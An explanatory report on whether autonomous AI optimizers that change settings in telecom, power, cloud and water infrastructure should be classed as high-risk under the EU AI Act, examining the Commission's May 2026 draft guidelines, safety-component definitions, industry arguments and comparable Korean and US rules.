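# Should autonomous optimizers running critical infrastructure be classed as low risk?

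## What autonomous optimizers do and what a risk tier decides

An autonomous optimizer is software that changes the settings of running infrastructure to improve a target such as cost, speed or energy use, without a person approving each change. Telecom companies, grid operators, cloud providers and water utilities can all use it because their systems have more settings than engineers can keep adjusting by hand. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into legal classes by risk, and the class determines how much a supplier must test, record and report. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would leave most optimizers out of the class with the heavy duties.

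### The closed loop

An operator may build a mobile network for the busiest hour of the day, with large cells (areas each served by one radio transmitter) that cover whole districts and smaller "capacity booster" cells that add room for traffic. At night the boosters are nearly idle but still draw power, so an energy saver switches them off. The purpose is to lower operating costs, according to *Specification level requirements* from 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile standards.

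3GPP's *Solutions for energy saving* details the procedure, which comes down to four steps. The software first *measures* by collecting traffic figures from the booster and from the neighbouring cells that could take over its users. It *infers* from those figures whether the neighbours have room, then *decides* to put the booster to sleep. Finally, it *executes* the decision by sending a configuration change, which alters the settings or data that control how running equipment behaves. The booster may hand its remaining users to a neighbour before it shuts down, and the controlling software receives a notification. The software then watches the load on the neighbours and wakes the booster when they fill up. An arrangement in which software measures a system, decides on a change and carries it out itself is called a closed loop.

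People still have a role in autonomous optimization. In one version of the 3GPP procedure, the operator sets the load thresholds and permitted hours in advance, and the base station then makes the changes itself. The operator receives a notification after each change.

The target is the volume of data the network delivers divided by the energy it consumes, measured in bits per joule. Suppose a large cell and a booster together use 1,000 joules to carry 10 million bits, or 10,000 bits per joule. If the booster uses 300 of those joules and the large cell can take over its traffic without using more energy, switching the booster off raises the figure to about 14,300. A cell with no traffic uses energy but delivers no data, so switching it off always raises the figure, whatever other purpose the cell may serve. Operators can write policies that give some services priority, but 3GPP lets them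 decide how much weight each factor gets.

Other infrastructure uses the same loop to control different quantities, and many of these loops are older than machine learning. Power grid software measures the frequency of the current and adjusts the output of generators or batteries to hold it steady. Cloud platforms monitor the load on their servers and move users' requests from one data centre to another. Cooling software in a data centre measures temperatures and adjusts fans and chillers. A water utility's pump controller can schedule pumping according to reservoir levels and electricity prices.

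### Advising, acting and the levels in between

An advisory system forecasts or recommends, while a person decides and acts. If the energy saver were advisory, it would show an engineer a list of quiet cells and wait for approval. The engineer could then catch a bad recommendation before it affected a customer, though an engineer who approves four hundred recommendations a night is a weak safeguard.

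Operators tend to move gradually from one form to the other. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of the French operator Orange described a progression in which software first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within set boundaries, and eventually coordinates operations across the whole network. *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks* (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025) lists some intermediate arrangements for security settings. Software may make low-risk changes alone and pass significant ones to a person, or it may act freely in some parts of a network while people keep direct control of the critical parts.

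The telecom industry rates network autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. *Levels of autonomous network* (2024), a 3GPP standard republished by the European standards body ETSI, divides network management into five kinds of task and assigns each to people, the system or both.

| Level | Carrying out changes | Measuring | Analysis | Decision | Setting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
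| 1 Assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 Preliminary | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 Intermediate | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 Advanced | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | System | System |

The important change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 a person still makes every decision and software carries it out. At Level 3 the system makes some decisions itself, in a closed loop, under rules that people have written. At Level 4 people help set the goal but do little else in the routine work, although Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* warns against imagining a network without an operations team. At every level, the ETSI standard gives a decision that a person has reviewed priority over the system's own.

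A company can be at different levels for different tasks, so announcements in this field are easy to misread. Rakuten reported in February 2026 that its Japanese mobile network had reached Level 4, but only for the energy efficiency of its radio equipment. Its software lowers transmission power or switches equipment off where no customers are present, and the company reports a 20% energy saving. A separate monitor tracks delays, data rates and dropped sessions to catch mistakes. In Britain, BT puts 4G capacity to sleep at sites run by its mobile subsidiary EE across the country, using machine learning to identify each site's quiet hours, according to Fierce Network's *BT embraces ‘cell sleep’ function to drive energy savings*.

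Other projects are at earlier stages or have other aims. Verizon and Ericsson are planning a nationwide US rollout of a controller that shapes antenna beams and steers traffic. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* reports that one of the controller's applications increased download throughput by up to 8.9% in the field, and names Level 4 as the longer-term goal. The Finnish operator Elisa credits AI automation with cutting network incidents by more than 80%, as Tomás (2026) reported in *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*. These are the companies' figures for their own systems, so they are better evidence that the software is running than of how well it works.

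In 2026, closed loops make live changes to particular functions of some large networks, but nobody runs a whole national network this way. Rakuten places most carriers at Level 2 or 3 and none at Level 5. In the survey behind IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators said they had a highly autonomous network. MTN, AT&T and Deutsche Telekom are among the companies turning to AI energy management, which industry executives quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos find AI's next big use case* (2026) still called a new use.

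### When automation counts as AI

A high level of autonomy does not prove that a system contains AI. The ETSI standard lists rule-based control alongside machine learning as a means of reaching autonomy, and Forbes and colleagues also treat autonomy as a concept independent of AI. According to Rakuten, Andy Tiller of TM Forum, the industry alliance behind the best-known version of the scale, accepts that sophisticated rules can diagnose faults and tune a network, but argues that Level 4 requires AI because it means coping with situations nobody anticipated. The two positions are compatible up to Level 3 but conflict above it. A regulator who used the level to decide whether a system contains AI would sometimes be wrong.

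The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), covers a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Those outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system does not have to learn after deployment. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, the definition leaves out systems whose rules come solely from people, which excludes scripted automation.

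So the energy saver can be either a script or an AI system, and it switches off the cell in both cases. If an engineer writes the rule "when load drops below 5% between one and five in the morning, switch the booster off", the software is a script, even if it controls thousands of cells. If the software learns each site's quiet hours from past traffic, as BT's does, or predicts where users will move, as Rakuten's does, it looks much more like an AI system.

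The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) were supposed to settle borderline cases, but they complicate the classification of this kind of software. Lawyers found in them an exemption for systems that improve mathematical optimisation, with an example from telecoms. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), machine-learning models that predict traffic in a satellite network in order to allocate its resources may fall outside the definition. An energy saver that predicts traffic in order to allocate power is similar. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* calls the exemption odd, since many AI tools only solve optimisation problems. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* points to a passage in the same guidelines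 that accepts the optimisation of a cost function as a possible objective of an AI system. The critics have the stronger argument, at least on clarity, because an operator could read the guidelines and still not know whether the Act covers its energy saver.

The distinction also affects how far evidence from past outages applies to AI optimizers. If a faulty change took down a network because the tool that sent it could reach every site at once, the lesson applies to an AI optimizer with the same access, since it makes no difference who or what worked out the change. But if a script failed because its author had not foreseen some condition, an AI system might have handled that condition well, or might have failed in a way no script would. ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), a report on managing networks without human intervention, similarly describes automation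 as predictable within the circumstances its designers planned for, and autonomy as able to adapt to new circumstances but less predictable. An outage that involved only scripts is therefore evidence about automatic change, and applying it to AI requires a further argument.

### What the high-risk label changes

A risk tier is a legal class that decides which duties apply to an AI system. The EU AI Act has four, which Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) set out in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*. The Act prohibits some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market but carry strict obligations. People using chatbots and similar systems must be told that they are dealing with AI. All other systems, such as spam filters and the AI in video games, carry few or no obligations. An optimizer that falls below the high-risk tier is loosely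 called "low risk", though the Act has no tier by that name.

The Act assigns these tiers mainly through use-based classification, in which the tier depends on a system's intended use. The same forecasting model can be in the lowest tier when a shop uses it to order stock and in the high-risk tier when a water company builds it into the equipment that monitors pressure for safety. This method lets a supplier work out the tier before selling the system. It accounts less well for reach, meaning how many sites, users or dependent services a single change can affect before someone stops it. For example, an energy saver has the same intended use whether it controls ten cells or ten thousand.

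The high-risk label would mean a good deal of work for the supplier of an energy saver. The first duty Irigoyen and colleagues list is a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The supplier would have to identify what could go wrong when the software switches cells off, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse, then reduce those risks and test the result. It would also have to keep technical documentation and build in logging, so that an investigator could reconstruct which cells were switched off and when. The system would have to meet legal requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and pass a conformity assessment before it enters the EU market.

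Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system can understand its output, override it and stop the system. It does not require them to approve each change, so a high-risk energy saver could still run in a closed loop, switching cells off by itself, as long as somebody had the means and the competence to intervene.

Article 73 also requires the supplier of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the energy saver is not classed as high-risk, none of these duties apply to it. Its supplier may log, test and report voluntarily, and the phone company that runs it must still follow telecom and security law, but AI regulators would not routinely learn that an optimizer had caused an outage.

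For now, the difference matters only for planning. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Systems in service by then, including optimizers that operators are installing now, may remain exempt for longer. Data Protection Report observed in 2025, when the earlier deadline still stood, that a system on the market before the duties began could stay outside them indefinitely unless it was substantially modified or a public authority used it.

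### Harm through a lost service, and failure in many places at once

The concern about optimizers rests on indirect harm, meaning injury caused by the loss of a service people depend on rather than by the equipment itself. Sharma (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*. An energy saver finds a cell with no traffic and switches it off. Its measurement and arithmetic are correct, but that cell was the only one providing emergency coverage in its area, so someone who then collapses at home cannot call an ambulance. Sharma, who works at the equipment maker Ericsson, proposes a numerical risk score to stop such commands before they take effect.

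Correlated failure is the failure of many systems at the same time because they share a cause or react to the same signal. For example, when a mobile service drops out, every phone in the area keeps trying to reconnect, which is sensible for each phone on its own. ETSI's 2026 report describes how these attempts can together build into a "signalling storm" that disturbs further network equipment and spreads the trouble beyond the original fault. An energy saver could produce a correlated failure through a shared cause if one wrong threshold went out to every base station in a country. Automatic control could also help prevent such failures. ETSI presents the storm as an argument for more autonomy, since software that detects an unusual traffic pattern early could limit the flow of reconnections before the equipment fails.

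There are three views on how the law should treat autonomous optimizers. The first is that they should be classed as high risk only if they directly protect people or property from physical harm, so that the heavy duties apply only where a malfunction can itself injure someone. The second is that the tier should depend on the consequences of failure, including for people who lose a service they depend on, whatever the software's stated purpose. The third is that the law should leave the AI system's tier unchanged and place the duties on the company that runs the infrastructure, which has to keep the service working whether a person, a script or an AI system made the last change.

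## How the law classes these systems today

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, treat an optimizer as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure it runs from physical harm. The wording of the AI Act allows broader interpretations, and a supplier has to check several provisions to find out how its system is classed.

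Article 6 of the Act has two routes into the high-risk class. Article 6(1) covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, together with the AI components inside them. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure (point 2). The supplier of a mobile network's energy saver or a water utility's pump controller would normally start with Article 6(2).

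Point 2 applies only if the supplier intends the system to serve as a safety component and to be used in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Most optimizers easily meet the condition about the sector. Under the guidelines, digital infrastructure includes cloud platforms, data centres, content delivery networks and public phone networks. The guidelines exclude the nuclear parts of power stations, which other EU law covers. It is harder to decide what counts as a safety component.

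The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still influence enforcement. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects national authorities to start from them (*EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*), so a supplier who departs from them will need to document its reasons.

### What the supplier says the system is for

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the supplier's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if its marketing promotes those uses. Under Article 25, a buyer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. This could happen to an operator that bought an energy-saving system and later relied on it to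 shut down overheating transmitters.

Adding a person to approve the system's decisions does not change its class. The European Commission reasons that high-risk status creates the duty of human oversight, so a supplier cannot use oversight to avoid that status. In principle, then, an advisory system and a closed-loop system with the same protective purpose belong in the same class. Some of the guidelines' examples are hard to reconcile with this.

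Splitting a system into parts does not keep it out of the high-risk class. If a forecaster and a controller together serve a high-risk purpose, the guidelines treat them as one system. The same rule applies to AI agents that act through linked steps.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall under an Annex III use but pose no significant risk, for instance because they only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare work for a person. A supplier that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The supplier of energy-saving software has neither duty if the software was never a safety component. The Act therefore gives regulators a list of the infrastructure systems exempted under Article 6(3), but not of the optimizers that never needed the exemption.

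An optimizer built into regulated equipment could still be high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers radio equipment such as mobile base stations. But here too the AI must be a safety component, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) narrowed this route further. An assessment no longer counts if the law requires it solely because of risks, such as radio interference, that do not affect health and safety. Few energy-saving optimizers are likely to become high-risk this way.

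### The definition of a safety component

Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component counts as a safety component either if it "fulfils a safety function" or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

The July 2026 amendment kept both tests, but a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Under a new Article 6(1a), AI systems used "solely" for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and similar aims are not safety components. Under Article 6(1b), however, such a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety". The European Parliament and Council explained that the old definition was unclear and risked extending the high-risk class too far.

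An energy saver fails the purpose test because it is meant to cut costs, and Article 6(1a) almost names this kind of system. Whether Article 6(1b) still covers it depends on whether cutting off a phone service "endangers" people who may need to call for help. The legislators did not settle that question, and their wording is the main legal support for classing optimizers by the consequences of failure.

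For ordinary products, the European Commission applies the failure test to optimizers. For example, an AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, even though its purpose is to save energy. Software that only learns when a household likes its heating on is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill. A system that times lift doors for efficiency is one, because a malfunction could injure someone.

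Under the same chapter, a risk must be more than theoretical to count as danger, and endangerment does not include financial loss, inconvenience or "minor service degradation" without a safety hazard. This excludes a slow download but leaves unclear whether a district losing its phone service for a night would count.

The meaning of "failure or malfunctioning" is also unclear. Under the guidelines, it includes wrong outputs, loss of function, drift, delays and misclassifications that lead to hazardous decisions. Sharma's hypothetical energy saver, which switched off an area's only emergency coverage, did what its designers asked. A regulator could call the result an incorrect output, since no competent engineer would have wanted it, but a supplier could reply that the system had worked and that the operator had chosen a poor target. The ambiguity matters more for optimizers than for alarms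 or brakes, because an optimizer can do harm by pursuing its target too well.

### The "not necessary" clause in Recital 55

Recital 55, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the EU's AI Act, says infrastructure is in Annex III because the failure of a safety component could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. It describes these safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of critical infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

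The clause fits a fire alarm well, since a data centre can run without one unless there is a fire, but it fits a cooling controller badly. Without cooling, the servers overheat and shut down, so the controller is necessary for the data centre to function. On a strict reading, it therefore cannot be a safety component, however much damage its failure might do. The same reasoning would exclude the software that balances supply and demand on a power grid, since no grid can run without that balancing. This result is perverse, because the more an operator depends on a controller, the stronger the argument for leaving it out of the high-risk class.

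The wording reflects a sensible distinction. EU machinery law uses almost the same phrase to separate safety components, such as guards and emergency stops, from the parts that make a machine work. Those working parts must still be safe, but the rules for the whole machine cover them. The AI Act has no equivalent assessment of a power grid as a single product, so the distinction leaves a gap for grids that does not exist for factory machines.

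The strict reading can also be challenged. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 3(14) does not mention whether a component is necessary. The European Parliament and Council rewrote that definition in July 2026 and did not add the clause. The European Commission also says that the term's meaning in the Act is independent of the definitions in product law, which makes it harder to apply a limit from machinery law.

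The Commission's draft does not quote the clause, but several of its examples consider whether infrastructure can operate without the AI system. The draft counts this as a reason for high-risk status in one example and against it in another. It classes a system that spots overweight loads on weak bridges as high-risk, and supports this by noting that the bridge can be managed without it, as with an emergency button. It classes a traffic analytics platform as not high-risk, partly because "Traffic systems can function without it".

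The two examples can be reconciled if a safety component is something that infrastructure could run without, but not safely. The bridge detector fits that description, but the analytics platform does not. An energy saver would still not count, since switching it off makes a network more expensive to run but no less safe. The grid balancer remains hard to classify, because the grid needs it both to run and to be safe.

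### Direct protection and the six functions

Paragraphs 178 to 194 of the draft apply the definition to critical infrastructure, and they are much stricter than the chapter on products. The main test is whether the system directly protects the infrastructure's *physical integrity* against risks that would lead to injury or property damage. Recital 55 had included direct protection of people's health and safety as an alternative. In the draft, harm to people counts mostly when it results from damage to the infrastructure.

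The European Commission lists six safety functions and says an AI system should count as a safety component in critical infrastructure "only if" it performs one of them.

| Function | Illustration in the draft |
|---|---|
| (a) Monitor and detect situations that may directly lead to physical harm | Detecting abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure |
| (b) Detect the need for maintenance or inspection that prevents physical harm | Finding worn parts |
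| (c) Prevent physical harm | Blocking a start-up after abnormal behaviour |
| (d) Control or limit possible physical harm | Controlling a function of the infrastructure and adjusting it |
| (e) Mitigate the consequences of possible physical harm | Triggering a safe stop |
| (f) Control or supervise another system that performs a safety function | Watching that system through sensors in real time |

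All six depend on what the system is meant to do. The list omits the failure test, which made the gas-appliance optimizer a safety component. The only reason the draft gives for dropping it is the general remark that the Act is a product-safety law. The new Article 6(1b), which applies across the whole Act, makes the omission harder to defend.

The next exclusion directly covers optimizers. Systems that are merely supportive, informational, organisational or "optimisation-oriented" (improving the infrastructure's efficiency or cost) are outside the class unless they also perform a direct protective function. This holds even if service is lost. According to the draft, the traffic analytics platform "may affect the availability of services" but is not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes.

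A controller is most likely to qualify under function (d), because a system that controls part of the infrastructure and adjusts it accordingly is very close to a closed loop. The supplier must still intend the adjustment to limit physical harm by protecting the infrastructure. A controller that slows a water utility's pumps to keep the pressure below the point where pipes burst would seem to qualify, but one that moves pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap would not.

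Many controllers both cut costs and protect the infrastructure. For example, a controller may look for the cheapest pumping schedule that stays within a pressure limit. The draft has no example of such a system, but its exclusions apply only to systems that are "merely" or "solely" for optimisation. A controller with a real protective task should therefore not escape the high-risk class just because it also saves money. The weakness is that the supplier writes the description and can present cost as the purpose and the pressure limit as an operating constraint. An authority would have to examine the design to see that the limit keeps the pipes intact.

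Backups also affect the classification, because paragraph 186 tells assessors to consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. If a mechanical valve releases excess pressure whatever the software does, a mistake by the pump controller matters less. This reasoning is reasonable, but the paragraph does not require the backup to have been tested or to be independent of the AI system. A second controller running the same software might count as redundant, but it would probably make the same mistake. The draft's example of a gas-pipeline maintenance tool does specify independence, since it relies on existing safety systems that "remain independently operational".

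Paragraph 185 excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm or damage caused by third parties from the high-risk class. Paragraph 187 does the same for pure cybersecurity tools, following Recital 55. An AI system that only detects hackers on a grid's communication network is therefore not high-risk, although a successful attack could cause extensive physical damage. AI that guards the physical perimeter of an electricity site, for example through cameras or radar, is high-risk.

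The last limit, in paragraphs 190 and 194, is that an AI system is high-risk only if its intended user is a critical entity, meaning an operator that a member state has formally identified as essential under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from that directive, but the definition describes facilities and networks necessary for an essential service. The restriction to designated operators is the Commission's interpretation.

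Suppose two neighbouring water companies buy the same AI pressure monitor, but the government has designated only one of them. The monitor is high-risk at that company and not at the other, although a burst pipe would cause similar damage at either. The supplier may not know which company is designated, because operators need not disclose their status. The European Commission says a supplier can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and a designated operator can demand this in its contracts without giving a reason. That could work for large buyers with good lawyers. But it gives up one advantage of use-based classification, that a supplier can work out the tier before it knows the customer.

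### Four of the draft's own examples

An AI system that a designated cloud provider uses to control fire alarms in its data centre is high-risk. Digital infrastructure is a listed sector, and the system's purpose is to protect the building and the people in it. The servers can run without the alarm, so the system also satisfies the clause in Recital 55, which mentions this case. No exemption under Article 6(3) applies, since the system plays a direct part in preventing damage and injury. Because all the criteria support the same classification, this example is a poor guide to harder cases.

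**Telecom network optimisation is not high-risk under the draft.** The draft groups systems that "optimise the network and adapt to tailored customer needs" with tools for managing trouble tickets, an AI user guide for technicians and software that predicts network load. The only reason it gives is that such systems should not be considered to have a direct safety function.

The systems in this group differ greatly in what they can do. A failed ticketing tool leaves a technician with a muddled queue, while an optimizer in a closed loop can switch off a transmitter. The European Commission does not consider whether the software acts by itself, how many sites it can reach, or whether the network carries emergency calls. An energy saver that forecasts traffic and puts cells to sleep combines two of the listed activities, and nothing in this example suggests the combination would be treated differently.

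The draft does not class as high-risk an AI system that helps to optimise an electricity grid by forecasting demand, because "core safety functions are handled separately". This is a better reason than the one for telecoms, since it depends on how the grid is built, which an authority can check. If protective relays disconnect an overloaded line regardless of the forecast, a bad forecast is less likely to damage the line. By the same reasoning, the exclusion would be in question if an operator removed the separate protection and let the forecast control the equipment.

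The draft is less consistent about software that detects anomalies in grid data. It classes such a system as high-risk if it supports decisions about "critical functions", including load distribution and grid stability. But it excludes a system that detects anomalies so that a human operator can check them, because this merely enriches the operator's decisions. Both systems are advisory and do nearly the same work. The more plausible distinction is that the high-risk system informs critical decisions as they arise, while the other mainly informs later improvements, but the draft does not make this clear. It also uses human involvement to justify the exclusion, after stating that human involvement does not affect a system's class.

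**The grid-imbalance forecaster is not high-risk.** An imbalance is a gap between the electricity producers feed into a grid and the amount users draw from it. Operators have to keep the gap small, and traders and power plants plan around forecasts of it. In the draft's example, an AI system makes these forecasts at intervals such as 15 minutes, with a human worker supervising. The forecasts support the operator's planning and directly influence companies in the electricity market.

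The European Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead people inside and outside the company, who might then run the wrong plants or make the wrong trades. This can make the grid unstable, which can lead to power failures. The Commission nevertheless does not class the system as high-risk, because it does not see "a direct link between the system and potential harm".

The draft thus accepts that the harm could happen but excludes the system because of the number of steps between the two. This is partly reasonable, because traders would have to act on a wrong forecast, the operator's checks would have to miss the problem, and the reserves would have to run out before anyone lost power, and each step is a chance to prevent the harm. But the draft never defines "direct". It could mean that no person is involved between the software's output and the harm, that few events separate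 them, or that the harm follows quickly. An optimizer that itself acted on the forecast, by charging and discharging batteries across a region, would remove several of the steps. Its supplier could not tell from the example whether the link would then be direct enough.

The missing definition also makes the examples hard to apply to other sectors. The draft classes a traffic-light controller as high-risk partly because gridlock could delay ambulances, and advocates of classifying systems by their consequences have good reason to cite this example. A supplier of telecom software could reasonably ask why a delayed ambulance is a direct harm and a failed emergency call is not.

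### Dates and the status of the draft

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

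Systems already in service are exempt from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline, 2 August 2030. According to a recital in the amending regulation, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully puts one unit into service before December 2027 can keep selling identical units later without meeting the requirements.

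A pressure controller that one utility installs in 2027 could spread to dozens of others in the 2030s and still fall under the old rules. Suppliers often update infrastructure software, and some of it retrains on new data. The recital does not explain how much change is significant, so how long the exemption lasts may depend on how regulators treat updates.

The Commission first consulted on its guidelines for high-risk classification from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the draft did not come out until 19 May. A second consultation opened the same day, and the Commission later extended its deadline from 23 June to 23 July.

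The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, one day after the consultation closed. The draft's account of a safety function already matches the new wording of Article 3(14), but the draft quotes the old definition and does not mention Article 6(1a) or 6(1b). The final version will have to explain how a list of six protective functions fits with a rule that any AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

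Secure Privacy reports that the European Commission intended to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. In early September, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still referred to draft guidelines and gave the same examples as in May, including the grid-imbalance forecaster. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by late November.

The Commission must review the list of uses in Annex III every year, and it can add new ones through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if certain conditions are met. It may therefore be able to bring some optimizers into the high-risk class without Parliament and the member states having to amend the Act themselves.

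### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if it operates in a listed field, such as energy supply, drinking water or transport, and can significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights. A power grid optimizer could therefore qualify without having any protective purpose, if its mistakes could put people at risk. The Act itself does not list telecom networks, so a phone company's energy-saving system would be less likely to qualify than under a broad reading of the EU rules.

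The US memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies only to AI that federal agencies use. Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters including health, safety and critical infrastructure. In a closed loop, the software's output is usually the only basis for the action, so more autonomous systems meet that part of the test more easily. A federal agency that let an optimizer run part of a power grid would still have to assess how serious the effects could be. A private phone company or utility using the same software would have no duties under the memo.

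## The case for keeping optimizers out of the high-risk class

The companies that would otherwise face heavy duties support the European Commission's narrow reading. In consultations during 2025 and 2026, associations for the telecom, electricity and software industries asked for a similar one. They and the Commission rely on four main arguments. The most important is about product safety, because two of the others depend on it.

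### Heavy duties should follow a protective function

Because the AI Act follows the model of EU product-safety law, the European Commission reasons that a system's class should depend primarily on the protective function the system itself performs, such as a fire alarm's. An energy saver has no such function, because nobody relies on it for protection. If both premises hold, it belongs outside the high-risk class, however important the network is. The Commission adds that the high-risk rules should be "targeted and proportionate" and avoid unnecessarily burdening most AI systems in the listed areas.

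Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025), which represent European telecom operators, reach the same conclusion by separating safety from security. Their October paper on simplifying EU digital law defines safety as avoiding harm to people or property, and security as availability, integrity and confidentiality. On these definitions, a network outage is a loss of availability and therefore a security failure, which falls outside the AI Act's concern with safety.

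The two associations wanted the Commission to exclude components designed solely to prevent indirect or consequential damage, non-physical harm, or damage by third parties. The draft guidelines of May 2026 exclude the last two in almost the same words but do not mention indirect damage. This omission matters for optimizers because the harm to a person who cannot call an ambulance is indirect. The draft's requirement of "direct" protection has much the same effect, but it is not the blanket exclusion that operators wanted.

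Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, similarly asked that the high-risk class cover only AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply and leave out "supportive or peripheral algorithms".

The obvious objection is that purpose is not the only criterion in product-safety law. Two law firm briefings, William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, treat the consequences of failure as a separate ground for classing a system as high-risk, the ground that applied to the gas-appliance optimizer. An argument from product safety therefore cannot justify a test based on purpose alone.

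Supporters of the exclusion can reply that the gas appliance harms people directly. When an energy saver fails, someone is injured only if they need help at that moment and have no other way to call for it. A failure test would therefore still exclude the energy saver if it counted only direct physical injury.

This is a good reply, but it shifts the defence from the software's purpose to how directly it can cause injury, and the Commission does not judge directness consistently. Its draft lists as high-risk a real-time translation tool that helps staff in a transport control centre talk to drivers. The tool does not protect a road or bridge from damage, and a mistranslation injures someone only if a driver acts on it. If that tool is high-risk, it is hard to see why software that can switch off transmitters is too far removed from injury to be included.

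The product-safety argument also does not support the industry's broadest request. According to GSMA's *Policy Guide*, the EU must exclude "use cases specific to mobile network operators" from the high-risk class. An AI controller that disconnects overheating batteries at the foot of a phone mast could be specific to mobile operators and would still have a protective function. The request in the joint paper of October 2025 is narrower and easier to defend.

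### Separate protection stands between an error and an injury

Infrastructure usually has safeguards that work without the optimizer, such as relief valves on water mains and protective relays on power lines. If an optimizer's error cannot injure anyone unless one of these safeguards also fails, then people's safety depends mainly on the safeguard, and the heavy regulatory duties should apply to it. The European Commission reasons this way when it excludes demand forecasting for power grids and maintenance software for gas pipelines from the high-risk class.

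In some of the European Commission's other examples, the protection is different: someone else has to act before the system's output has any effect. The Commission excludes software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, partly because the software cannot act by itself and a false warning does not cause an outage. It excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems, and a traffic analytics platform partly because it does not directly trigger changes on the road.

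An optimizer in a closed loop acts by itself, so these examples do little to justify excluding it. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the software industry's response to the draft, has the same limitation. BSA wants the Commission to confirm that a system is not a safety component if a person reviews its output and it cannot act directly on the systems it analyses. An energy saver that switches off cells without approval meets neither condition.

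A more serious objection is that the safeguard may not be independent of the optimizer, because the optimizer may configure it. For example, a relay trips at a set threshold. If the optimizer can raise that threshold to let a line carry more power in cold weather, a single mistake could both overload the line and stop the relay from tripping. In a mobile network, the backup for a sleeping booster cell is often a neighbouring cell that the same energy saver controls.

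The optimizer and the backup may also share data. If a cooling optimizer and an overheating alarm use the same thermometer and it reads too low, the room can overheat without setting off the alarm.

Suppose an optimizer makes a dangerous error on one day in 1,000, and its backup would fail to respond on one day in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide on about one day in a million. If half of the optimizer's errors come from bad data that also stops the backup from responding, the failures coincide on about one day in 2,000, or 500 times as often. We can therefore infer little about risk from the presence of a backup until someone has checked what it shares with the optimizer.

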